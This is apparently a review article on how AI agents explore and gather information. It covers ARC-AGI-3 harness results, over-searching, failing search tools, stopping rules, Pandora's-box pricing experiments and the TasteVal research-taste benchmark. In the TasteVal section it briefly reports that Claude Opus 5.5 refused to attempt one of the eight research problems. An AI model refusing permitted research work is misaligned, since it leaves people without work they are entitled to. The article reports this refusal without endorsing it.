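| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
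| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's score depended heavily on how much it reasoned when it used the Standard harness, but hardly at all when it used the Provider Adapter, perhaps because the Standard harness made it keep working out things it had already worked out.

The bottom row is the most surprising because, with reasoning set to "none", Astra should have had little or no private reasoning to preserve, yet the Provider Adapter still raised its score by more than 60 points. The better handling of its history probably accounts for most of that gain. Oddly, Astra also did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. It may have done its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness kept. Chance may also play a part, since the foundation runs each test only once.

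Memory accounts for much of the difference between 62.7% and 99.9%, just as written notes helped agents on the hidden map and in Alchemy. It doesn't account for the rise in scores on a minimal harness from 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months, except to the extent that newer models write better notes.

### What the better models did differently

Astra's notes were unusually precise. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did, and the order of its planned steps. One note listed the coordinates of three controls, so Astra could refer to "rotate" and know where to click. In a separate test with a harness that let it run code, Astra wrote programs to model the game and plan its moves. In a maze game with moving guards, one of these programs checked its predictions against what had happened.

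At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people, even in games they eventually solved.

That total combines two skills. A player can save actions by learning the rules from fewer experiments or by finding a shorter route once it knows them. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests separating these skills by comparing a first attempt with the fewest actions needed by someone who already understands the game. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra doesn't make this comparison, so it's unknown how much of the 51.7% comes from better exploration.

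Replays suggest that much of the progress comes from learning more from each observation. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Opus 4.8 saw one object in ar25 move left as another moved right, worked out the mirror rule by the fifth frame, and completed the level in 24 actions. Opus 4.7 took 136 actions and never stated the rule. In its May analysis, however, ARC Prize wrote that Opus 4.7 read the mirrored movement correctly by step 4, so the two accounts may describe different runs. In another game, Opus 4.7 never identified which object it controlled in 295 actions, while Opus 4.8 realized at frame 30 that switches connected the parts of a maze and went on to complete three levels.

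Exploration without this kind of understanding can also make substantial progress when many actions are allowed. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that played six preview games without a language model. It maps every state it has seen and heads for the nearest action it hasn't tried. With 4,000 actions per game, it completed 19 of 52 levels. On the three private games, an agent based on GPT-4.1 completed 5 levels, one fewer than a player that acted at random. But the program needs far too many actions to do well under the final scoring, which favors players that can guess the rule from a few examples.

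A harness called Schema makes a model write the rules of the game as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) reports a score of about 99% on the public games in July with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, months before any model came close to that on the official leaderboard. The team used Fable 5 to rerun the games on which Opus 4.8 scored below 80 and kept the better score, which somewhat inflates the figure. Even so, models of mid-2026 could evidently find the rules of these games when a harness made them check their theories.

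### Learning the genre in advance

A model may also need less exploration because it was trained on similar games. Opus 5 made the first major jump on the leaderboard, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that it completed five public games that no model had beaten before. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and hasn't explained the gain.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a test of Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 by much less there than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games.

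Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that one weak game may be an isolated setback, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning has since agreed that Opus 5's gains were broader, though smaller. But if a model can state the rules before it moves, its low action count reflects what it already knew and is weak evidence of how it explores.

### The limits of the games

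In March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* attributed part of the gap between people and AI to poor exploration strategies. By September, Astra was learning and completing unfamiliar games in about half as many actions as people, which shows that language models can explore efficiently. The weak results on budgeted search tasks, many of them from 2025 models or models with little reasoning, don't describe what the best agents of late 2026 can do.

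An agent that can work out a game's rules can still miss other kinds of information. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.37% on ARC-AGI-3 but missed about half of the relevant facts in Ask2Decide, where the records look complete, unlike a game without instructions.

Efficiency in these games is also measured only by the number of actions, so a model can think for any length of time between them without penalty. An agent that replaces an experiment with a long calculation will look efficient even if the experiment would have been cheaper. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Experiments are also safe, because a player can restart a level and in some games undo an action.

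In *ARC-AGI-3*, the prompt gives the model the aim of winning, and every game has a way to win. Finding out what counts as winning serves that aim, so it is instrumental information-seeking. The paper describes players as choosing what to aim for partly from their "own intrinsic drive", but this doesn't show that success requires curiosity.

Agents get no reward for learning more than a level requires, and doing so uses up actions. An agent that liked to investigate for its own sake would probably still have spent some actions on objects that didn't matter. Astra took so few actions that it could have done little of this. But it also had limited opportunity to explore, because a level ends as soon as the player wins.

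## Do agents stop searching when searching no longer helps?

A level of ARC-AGI-3 ends automatically when the agent succeeds, but an agent searching for facts has to decide when to stop. It must judge whether it has enough information, whether another query might help, and whether the answer is available.

### Questions that have no answer

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues studied this decision in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (January 2026), using 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable ones are about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some leave out a needed detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which may mean the country or the US state). The answerable questions are similar in length and content. The right response to an unanswerable question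 is to decline to answer, and pointing out the problem or asking what the user meant counts as declining.

Nine models from 2024 and 2025 answered the questions with and without a Wikipedia search tool, which they could use up to ten times per question.

| Average of nine models | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions answered correctly | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Unanswerable questions declined | 54.7% | 47.7% |
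| Tokens per correct response | 382 | 765 |

Searching improved the models' performance on answerable questions by 13.3 percentage points but lowered the rate at which they declined unanswerable ones by 7.0 points. Xie and colleagues report these as relative changes, a gain of 24.0% and a loss of 12.8%. Most of the loss comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which declined 60.8% of unanswerable questions without search and 27.5% with it. The rate for the other eight models fell by only about 2.5 points on average, and Kimi-K2's rose slightly.

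The last row of the table is the study's measure of efficiency:

$$\text{tokens per correct response} = \frac{\sum (g + 0.25\,x + 500\,s)}{\text{number of correct responses}}$$

For each question, $g$ is the number of tokens the model writes, $x$ the number it reads and $s$ the number of searches. The weights reflect typical prices, at which a search costs about as much as 500 written tokens. If a model writes 200 tokens, reads 1,200 and searches twice on each question, its cost per question is equal to that of 1,500 written tokens. If it responds correctly to half the questions, its score is 1,500 divided by 0.5, or 3,000. Declining an unanswerable question counts as correct.

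A higher score doesn't prove that any search was unnecessary, since useful searches use tokens too. Xie and colleagues therefore looked for unnecessary searches in two other ways. First, they varied the maximum number of searches OpenAI's o4-mini could make. Its accuracy over both kinds of question was 57.4% with no searches, 60.9% with up to three and 60.1% with up to nineteen. Raising the limit from three to nineteen roughly doubled the tokens per correct response, from 4,661 to 9,120, without improving accuracy.

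Second, they took correct responses, removed the searches one at a time from the end, and made the model answer using only the searches that remained. Six models had made 0.62 searches per question on average but needed only 0.36, an excess of 70.5%, or about one unneeded search for every four questions. Because this method classifies searches in hindsight, it counts a sensible check that confirmed the answer as excess.

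### What makes it worse

Xie and colleagues found higher costs in three conditions, though only one of them clearly involves more searching.

The first is reasoning, which raised o4-mini's tokens per correct response from 517 to 1,492 when it went from low to high effort. It answered 0.5 percentage points more of the answerable questions and declined 1.2 points fewer of the unanswerable ones. The measure includes reasoning tokens, so it would have risen even if the number of searches had stayed the same. A version of o4-mini built for long research tasks used about 38,900 tokens per correct response, 221 times as many as GPT-4o mini without search.

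Noisy sources have a clearer effect on how much models search. When a messy collection of web pages replaced Wikipedia, models searched much more and used 2,607 tokens per correct response, up from 733. They were almost as good as before at answering questions and at declining to answer.

In long conversations, GPT-4o mini became less likely to decline a question if the earlier questions had been answerable, but not if they had all been unanswerable. The cost of running it rose in both cases, and some of that rise is unavoidable because the model has to read a longer conversation each time.

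Knowing when to stop searching is difficult partly because documents mostly record what people know. Of the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions, only 13% to 22% indicated that the question had no answer. A model that finds no answer therefore usually has to infer what its failed searches mean. Warning models that a question might be unanswerable raised the share of such questions they declined from 50.2% to 60.2%, but lowered their scores on answerable questions by 1.5 points.

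### A search tool that fails

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether agents draw that conclusion when a source keeps failing. Each question requires two facts and comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain what the agent needs. With each of its eight actions, the agent can search the paragraphs, look up a keyword or give its answer.

When the tool fails, it returns a paragraph that belongs to a different question. It may fail throughout, recover after one, two or three bad results, start failing at the third result, or work normally. An agent that quits at the first bad result will sometimes abandon a tool that was about to recover, but if it never quits, it will use up its whole budget when the tool keeps failing.

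The researchers recorded three things separately:

- **Judgment:** after each result, they copied the conversation, asked the agent on the copy whether the result was useful or useless, and discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the run.
- **Belief:** on another copy, they asked three of the models how likely they were to succeed if they continued and if they answered immediately.
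- **Action:** they noted what the agent actually did next.

The next table covers questions where the source failed throughout and the agent judged five results in a row useless. It shows how often the agent then answered without help before running out of actions.

| Agent | Questions | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 3 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 282 | 1 (under 1%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 292 | 1 (under 1%) |
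| Qwen3-32B | 284 | 19 (7%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 284 | 1 (under 1%) |
| Search-R1 | 165 | 29 (18%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65 | at most 36 (55%) |

(For the two Claude models, the judgments come from a second run on the same questions.)

Six of the seven agents called a failing source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. The seventh, Sonnet 5, has no figure because the researchers saved too few of its judgments. Most of the agents could tell useful results from useless ones, since they usually recognized a needed paragraph when they first saw it. The exception was Search-R1, a small model trained with reinforcement learning to use a search engine. It also called 89% of genuine results useless, so its judgments aren't very informative.

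Agents would often have done better to stop searching. When the researchers forced Haiku 4.5 to answer after five useless results, it was right on 114 of the 284 questions, evidently from memory. In one run, it called every result irrelevant and recalled the fact it needed at the sixth step, but kept searching until it had no actions left. The three smallest models were right 15% to 17% of the time when forced to answer, compared with at most 7% when they continued.

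The agents' own estimates also did not consistently favor continuing. Qwen3-8B overestimated its chances, but Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its estimates favored answering, and Qwen2.5-7B answered at 267 of 2,443 such points. These estimates are self-reports and may not be what guides a model's choices.

The basic prompt partly justifies the agents' continued searching. It describes the task as answering questions by interacting with a knowledge base, and it doesn't mention the limit of eight actions or that a missing answer counts as wrong. An agent that took this literally had no stated reason to stop and some reason to think it shouldn't answer from memory. The result with this prompt therefore shows that agents don't act on their judgments by stopping, but it is less clear whether they should have stopped.

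### Is the judgment at fault after all?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, attribute the problem to distorted judgment instead. They gave models irrelevant search results and checked whether they chose to search again or open one of the useless pages. Almost all the models did roughly 15% to 30% better when the results appeared as outside information than when the conversation showed the model had written the query itself.

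This test scored the model's next action, so it doesn't show whether the model misjudged the results or judged them correctly and opened a page anyway. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, agents judged search results accurately even when they could see their own queries, but those results were on an unrelated topic and so were easy to dismiss. When the failed results were on the right topic, the share that agents called useless fell to between 76% and 97%, so poor judgment may matter more in ordinary searches. Even then, after judging results useless five times, the unaided agents gave an answer on at most 23% of questions.

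### Stopping on the evidence or by the clock

An agent may stop searching at a sensible moment even if it ignores its search results. Suppose it always answers at its sixth action. If the source fails from the start, the agent will have seen five useless results by then, and it will seem to have stopped because of them.

To tell the two apart, Zhang, Wan and colleagues compare decisions at the same step. After five results, for example, one agent may have judged all five useless, while another judged the third useful and the last two useless. An agent that keeps track of failures should be more likely to give up in the first case. One that goes by the clock will be equally likely to answer in both. The time-matched contrast averages this difference over several steps:

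$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,(p_t - r_t)}{\sum_t w_t}, \qquad w_t = \frac{n_t m_t}{n_t + m_t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of results so far, from three to six. The agent answers at a share $p_t$ of decisions when it has judged every result useless, and at a share $r_t$ when it judged the latest useless but an earlier one useful. There are $n_t$ decisions of the first kind and $m_t$ of the second, and the calculation gives more weight to steps with more decisions. It leaves out the final action, when any agent has to answer or fail.

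A positive $\Delta$ means that the agent stops in response to a run of failures. Stopping because of a clock or a deadline would give a value of zero. A negative value means that the agent is more likely to answer if it found something useful earlier. That can be reasonable, so the researchers also estimated the effect of each further judgment that a result was useless, holding earlier useful results constant. In the three smallest models, each such judgment lowered the chance of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points.

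### What changed the agents' behavior

The researchers then gave the agents information they might have been missing, adding it to the prompt one condition at a time. The table gives $\Delta$ for the four models the researchers tested most fully.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
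| Budget stated | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Stopping rule stated | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Price per search stated | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Running count of useless results | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | not run |
| Stopping rule enforced by the harness | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

Qwen3-8B stopped searching sooner when it was allowed to answer from memory, but the evidence had little effect on when it stopped. When the source was set to recover after three failures, the model answered 55% of questions before seeing any genuine results.

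Stating a budget, showing a counter and warning that a missing answer counts as wrong made the three smallest models wait until the deadline to answer. Between 51% and 79% of their answers on a failing source came at the last possible action. Doubling the budget to 16 actions moved the typical answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth, with no gain in success. Qwen3-32B answered earlier, at about the sixth action, but was no more likely to answer after a run of failures than after a mixed history.

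The stated rule was to stop after five useless results in a row. Only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed it, and only in part. Showing agents their count of useless results didn't make them stop at five, so losing count wasn't the only reason they kept searching.

In the price condition, a correct answer earned 1 point and each search or lookup subtracted 0.05, so five useless calls cancelled a quarter of the reward for a correct answer. The three smallest models still mostly answered at the deadline and did no better than with the budget alone. Qwen3-32B responded slightly to the evidence, but its contrast fell to +0.04 when the researchers compared only runs with the same pattern of failures.

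Haiku 4.5 did much better with the price prompt. It answered almost every question on a failing source, and its average success rose from 52% to 66%, compared with 61% under the enforced rule. Yet it was hardly more likely to stop after a longer run of failures. The price prompt also includes the budget and the penalty for a missing answer, and Haiku was not tested with those alone, so the improvement may not be due to the price. Some fixes to how the software read Haiku's replies also favored this condition.

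### A rule that the agent can't ignore

Under the enforced rule, once the agent has judged five results in a row useless, the harness allows it only to answer. This guarantees a positive $\Delta$, so the useful tests are whether agents succeed more often and whether they stop at the same point when the budget changes. Average success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Haiku 4.5, and doubling the budget didn't change where they stopped. The rule also did better than a version that replaced the agent's judgments with random signals.

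The limit of five was chosen for sources that recover after at most three failures. When the source recovered after five, the rule made agents quit just too soon, and Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 41% to 20%.

The right limit depends on how much another search is likely to help. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers a related problem, in which an agent can search for a missing requirement or get it from a person, and proves that the best policy is to limit the number of failed searches. While the agent waits for the person, it should keep searching only if the chance of success, multiplied by the fee and waiting time that a success would save, exceeds the cost of a search.

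Some agents also leave a failing source quickly when they have an alternative. When the researchers added a slower backup search, Qwen3-32B had switched to it by the fourth action on 95% of questions with a failing main source, compared with 73% for Qwen3-8B and only 17% for Llama-3.1-8B. The stronger models may therefore persist with a single source partly because they are reluctant to answer without evidence.

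### Larger models and longer searches

Most of these results come from small models answering short questions, and the strongest models of late 2026 weren't tested. Sonnet 5, the most capable of the seven, was the only one whose stopping partly followed the evidence without any prompting. After the same number of actions, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer when sources had failed from the start than when they had failed from the third result. It still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it. Sonnet 5 was tested on only 100 questions, and the researchers hadn't planned the comparison.

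Turning on reasoning raised the share of questions Qwen3-32B answered on a failing source from 11% to 97%, but the model was just as quick to abandon sources that were about to recover.

In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) followed six larger open models through 830 much harder questions, with up to 128 turns for each. People had labeled the relevant documents in advance, so the researchers could tell that between 77% and 94% of searches found nothing new. The most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, got 74% of the questions right with a median of 14 searches, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, got 38% right with a median of 33.

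These figures don't mean that four out of five searches were mistakes. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were about two to three times as long as successful ones, and in roughly half or more of the failed runs the agent never found a document that contained the answer. It had good reason to keep looking, though perhaps in a different way, and Liu, Mao and colleagues call this "rational continuation under failed retrieval". Stronger evidence of waste is that 58% to 74% of the searches agents made after finding such a document added nothing. Even some of those may have been reasonable checks, since the agent had no labels showing that it was done.

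Coding agents have a clearer signal of when to stop, because they can run tests. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) estimates that Qwen3.6-27B could have saved 57% of its cost in one harness, and 25% in another, by stopping at a passing test whenever that wouldn't have hurt the result. But an agent can't know in advance when stopping is harmless. Always stopping at the first passing test saved 24% to 31% of the cost and lowered the success rate by up to 3.9 percentage points.

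### Too little here, too much there

Other agents stop too soon. *CAVEAT* (2026) found that shopping agents often bought an acceptable product after comparing only a few visible options. When a site made one inferior product more prominent, purchases of it rose from 0 to 48 in 60 runs, although agents had already looked at it in 45 of 60 runs before the change. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), an agent tended to write its report after one shallow pass unless an outside program made it continue.

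An agent that searches until it finds something that looks like an answer can fail in both ways. If the first page of a shop is full of acceptable products, the agent will stop almost at once and miss the better one on page three. If a source is dead, nothing will look like an answer, so the agent will continue until its budget runs out. This habit ignores how likely the next search is to help and how much of the budget it will use. The negative contrasts in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* are consistent with such a habit, because agents were more likely to answer after finding something useful than after a run of failures.

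Stopping after a set number of turns would have a similar effect, since questions need different numbers of searches. *DoGBench* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models may rely on cues like the number of turns instead of checking whether they have the decisive fact.

Qwen2.5-7B made both mistakes in the same experiment. It answered at 34% of its decision points after one or two failed results, and at 2% after four or five. Part of this drop is due to selection, because the questions on which it was ready to guess had already dropped out. By guessing early, it gave up on sources that were about to recover and got only 15% to 16% of those questions right, compared with 33% to 41% when the prompt stated its budget. When it didn't guess early, it usually searched to the end.

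Training may push an agent to stop searching or to keep going. When a source was failing, Search-R1 answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched until its budget ran out on 45%. A general preference for more or less information would explain only one of these behaviors. An example in *SAAS* (2026) illustrates how rewarding only the final answer can encourage repeated queries.

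Agents sometimes search too long and sometimes stop too early, so telling them to search less would make some of their decisions worse. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a harness that corrects both errors. It prompts the agent to stop after several searches in a row have yielded little, and to search once more if recent results have been useful but the agent tries to answer before it has enough support.

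## Do agents weigh the price of information?

An agent that weighs the price of information should buy less of it as the price rises. There are hints that Claude Sonnet 4.5 does this, as it asked a busy executive fewer questions than it asked a user who was waiting to answer. But several small models kept querying a failing source even when each search had a stated price. Neither experiment gave the agent the odds that a question or search would help. A researcher who fixes both the odds and the price can calculate the best decision exactly and compare it with what the agent does.

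### Checking a box before choosing it

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) uses a version of Pandora's box, a search problem that the economist Martin Weitzman analyzed in 1979. One of several boxes contains a prize worth 1, and the agent knows how likely each box is to hold it. At each step, the agent can check a box for the prize or commit to a box and end the game. Every check multiplies the final reward by a discount factor $\gamma$.

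Suppose a prize is in one of three boxes, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Committing to the first box yields 0.6 of the prize on average. If each check reduces the prize to 90% of its current value, the agent should check the first box before committing. If that box is empty, the second box has a probability of 0.75. Another check would reveal which box holds the prize and leave 90% of its current value, which is better than the 75% expected from guessing. The whole plan yields an average of 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.864 of the original prize.

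If each check leaves only 50% of the prize, a second check is no longer worth making. Checking once and then guessing if the box is empty yields 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75) = 0.45, while guessing immediately yields 0.6, so the agent should guess without checking. With these probabilities, the two options are equal when a check leaves two thirds of the prize.

In general, if $q$ is the probability of the likeliest box in the remaining set $S$, and $S'$ is the set without that box, the best achievable reward is

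$$V(S) = \max\{\,q,\ \gamma\,(q + (1-q)\,V(S'))\,\}$$

with $V = 1$ when only one box remains. (The paper also gives a shorter rule, which is to commit when $q$ exceeds $\gamma$. This is exact for two boxes, but it can recommend too many checks when there are three. With a discount of 0.65, it calls for a check in the example above, although checking yields 0.585 and committing yields 0.6.)

Ding and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, play 100 games with three boxes and various discounts. They counted how often its moves matched the full calculation.

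| Condition | Matched the best policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No probabilities, no reasoning | 11% | 0.441 |
| No probabilities, reasoning | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities, no reasoning | 20% | 0.436 |
| Probabilities and reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |
| Best policy | 100% | 0.649 |

The model's unaided reasoning was better than the rise from 23% to 94% suggests. The best policy always starts with the most likely box, and a model that doesn't know the probabilities can pick that box only by luck. Even a perfect reasoner would have matched the best policy in only about a third of the games. In one transcript, the model assumed that the boxes were equally likely, calculated that guessing was worth 0.33 and checking 0.13, and sensibly chose to guess.

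Comparing the two conditions in which the model had the probabilities is more informative. In one game, the three boxes had probabilities of 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28, and each check cut the prize to a fifth of its value. Without reasoning, the model checked the first box, then the second, and then guessed the third, by which time the prize was worth 0.04. With reasoning, it calculated that committing to the second box had an expected value of 0.68, compared with only 0.192 for checking it first, so it committed without checking.

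A small model can therefore weigh the price of information against its benefit if it has all the numbers and room to reason. The instructions called the model "a rational agent" and told it to balance gathering information against acting in time, so the experiment doesn't show that it would make this comparison unprompted.

### When the agent has to find the odds

In ordinary work, agents aren't given a list of probabilities. Ding and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on 1,000 questions about obscure facts. The model could answer each question from memory or search once first. Searching multiplied the reward by a stated discount between 0.1 and 0.65. If the discount is 0.5 and searching leads to a correct answer 58% of the time, the expected reward from searching is 0.29 of the full reward, so the model should search only when its chance of being right from memory is below 29%.

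| Strategy | Searched first | Correct | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always search | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model without reasoning | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Model with reasoning | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Model with reasoning and its odds of being right | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

Without reasoning, the model searched almost every time, whatever the price. Reasoning made it search less, but the price still had only a weak effect on whether it searched. The model tended to answer if it could produce a plausible answer and to search if it couldn't. It rarely assessed how likely its answer was to be right.

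Given an estimate of that likelihood, the model searched often when the penalty for searching was small and seldom when it was large. The estimate raised the reward by only 0.010, compared with 0.039 from turning on reasoning.

The model couldn't have supplied good odds itself. Its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average. Ding and colleagues had to correct it with a statistical adjustment fitted to other questions, which cut the gap to about 3 points. The model knew fewer than a quarter of the answers, so the original gap must have been mostly overconfidence. If the model had acted on that confidence, it would hardly ever have searched, because a search was worth at most about 0.38 even at the lowest price. Yet it searched on 61% of questions, so its choices apparently didn't follow its stated confidence either.

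The third task resembles the earlier example of a file with two possible formats. The agent has to extract an answer from a data file without knowing which character separates the columns, which quotation mark the file uses, or whether to skip the first row. It can test one of these properties at a time or run its code on a guess, and each action reduces the reward. The file name gives a hint, since a name containing "tsv" probably means tabs separate the columns. The reduction for running the code ranged from half to four times the reduction for a test. When running the code reduces the reward only a little, an agent that is fairly sure of the format should run it without testing first.

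At every price, Qwen3-8B ran a test before running any code. It was then trained by reinforcement learning on 1,400 files, each at four relative prices, with a reward that included the costs. Training cut the average number of tests per file from 2.67 to 2.13 and raised the reward from 0.229 to 0.259, but the model still always ran a test first. This looks more like a habit than a judgment, because it persisted across an eightfold change in relative price.

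A separate small model estimated each file's format from its name and gave the agent the probabilities. The agent then began to run code first on some files, and did so less often as the penalty for running code rose. When the agent was also trained, its reward rose to 0.268. Nearly all of the improvement over ordinary training came when the penalty for running code was low. When that penalty was four times the penalty for a test, always testing first did about as well.

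The probabilities also have to be reasonably accurate. When the researchers deliberately supplied 95% confidence in wrong formats, the reward fell to 0.203, well below what the trained agent earned without any probabilities. So Qwen3-8B can do the calculation, but it doesn't produce the probabilities the calculation needs, and it can't be relied on to notice when the ones it is given are wrong.

### What is it worth to interrupt someone?

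Larger models might estimate the odds better. The value-of-information method described earlier, which Dong and colleagues published in January 2026, depends on good estimates because its program uses the model's own estimates to decide whether to interrupt the user. The next table shows how the method did as questions became more expensive, using Gemini 2.5 Flash on a mix of animal-guessing and medical diagnosis tasks. The alternatives include asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's confidence passes a threshold, with the best number or threshold chosen afterwards.

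| Price per question | Reward with the method | Reward with the best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (ask nothing) |

At the highest price, the method did worse than never asking. The program asks a question only when it expects the benefit to exceed the price, so unless the loss was due to chance, the model must have overestimated how much its questions would help. The diagnoses are a likely source of the error, because the models' probabilities were less accurate for illnesses than for animals, and a correct diagnosis earned 10 points while correctly identifying an animal earned 1. Such errors do little harm at low prices, since most questions are worth asking anyway.

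Dong and colleagues also let the models decide by prompting them to judge whether they were confident enough to act. In some cases this worked better than never asking or always asking a set number of questions, but it was inconsistent and generally did worse than the more structured methods.

Estimating whether a search is worthwhile can leave an agent worse off than always searching. *SearchHorizonBench* (2026) tests an agent that answers a question twice from memory and searches only if the two answers disagree. Compared with always searching, this saves 3,451 tokens per question, but the two trial answers use 2,210, leaving a net saving of 1,241. The success rate also falls by 1.87 percentage points. At one of the benchmark's token prices, the net saving is worth only about 0.6 points, so the agent would have done better to search every time.

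### Information that wouldn't change the decision

A query can reveal a great deal and still be of no use. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (Yang, Deen and colleagues, 2026) measured this in September with pairs of language models. One model, the sender, writes a request for a receiver, which may be any of five models that tend to misread different things. Before writing it, the sender can ask the receiver a test question to help work out which model it is. The researchers measured misreadings with a separate multiple-choice test of what the request was asking for.

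They compared two rules for choosing a limited number of test questions. One selects the questions that reveal most about the receiver's identity, and the other selects those most likely to lead to a better choice of wording.

| Rule | Receiver identified | Requests misread |
|---|---|---|
| No test questions | 24.6% | 3.84% |
| Most informative, in 20% of cases | 28.5% | 3.83% |
| Most valuable, in 20% of cases | 28.3% | 3.79% |
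| Most informative, in every case | 44.0% | 3.80% |
| Identity known | 100% | 3.77% |

With the same number of questions, the two rules identified the receiver about equally well. But the rule based on value closed 78% of the gap between knowing nothing and knowing the receiver's identity, while the rule based on information closed only 5%. The receiver's identity doesn't matter when one wording is best for all five receivers, so the value rule applied its questions to cases where the sender would have used a different wording for a different receiver.

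The practical benefit was only about 0.05 percentage points, and a second set of questions gave a similar but statistically uncertain result. The experiment is better evidence for the distinction than for the method's usefulness.

The sender's good estimates came from small predictors that Yang and colleagues had trained on past misreadings. When they instead used a language model's own estimates of how well each wording would work, the sender never asked a test question, because the estimates were so coarse that no question ever seemed able to change its choice. In the diagnosis game, poor estimates had the opposite effect and made Gemini ask too much.

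A similar problem arises when software decides which tools to offer an agent. In *Scores Are Not Decisions*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that relevance scores alone can't determine the right choice when tools have different costs. For example, suppose a tool worth 0.6 costs 0.9 and another worth 0.4 costs 0.3. Only the second is worth more than it costs, but a rule based only on relevance will never pick it without also picking the first. On simulated customer-service tasks, a separate program that accounted for costs reduced the number of information tools offered to the agent from 7 to 4.4, with about the same success.

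### Choosing experiments better than experts

The strongest evidence that an agent can use its own judgment to spend a limited budget well comes from tests on AI research problems. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems, including choosing training data and making a model resist malicious prompts. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on a single H100, a powerful AI chip.

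The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code for every participant, so skilled programmers had no advantage. The researchers also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them attempted each problem, using the coding agent but making their decisions without AI help. The best expert attempt on each problem became the standard.

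Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much computing time the expert and the model needed to reach the same score:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{hours the expert needed}}{\text{hours the model needed}}$$

If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 in the October 2026 results, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results differed greatly between problems, and Opus 5.5 refused to attempt one of them. An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84, and GPT-4, from 2023, had 0.03.

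This is the strongest evidence that an agent can judge what information is worth. Opus 5.5 wasn't told how likely an experiment was to succeed, so it had to estimate this itself, which Qwen3-8B failed to do. Each poor choice used up computing time.

Another test suggests that recent models do have useful expectations, which can save a researcher the expense of running an experiment whose result is predictable. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions and earlier results. The best predictions were about halfway in accuracy between repeating the last score and the limit set by random variation.

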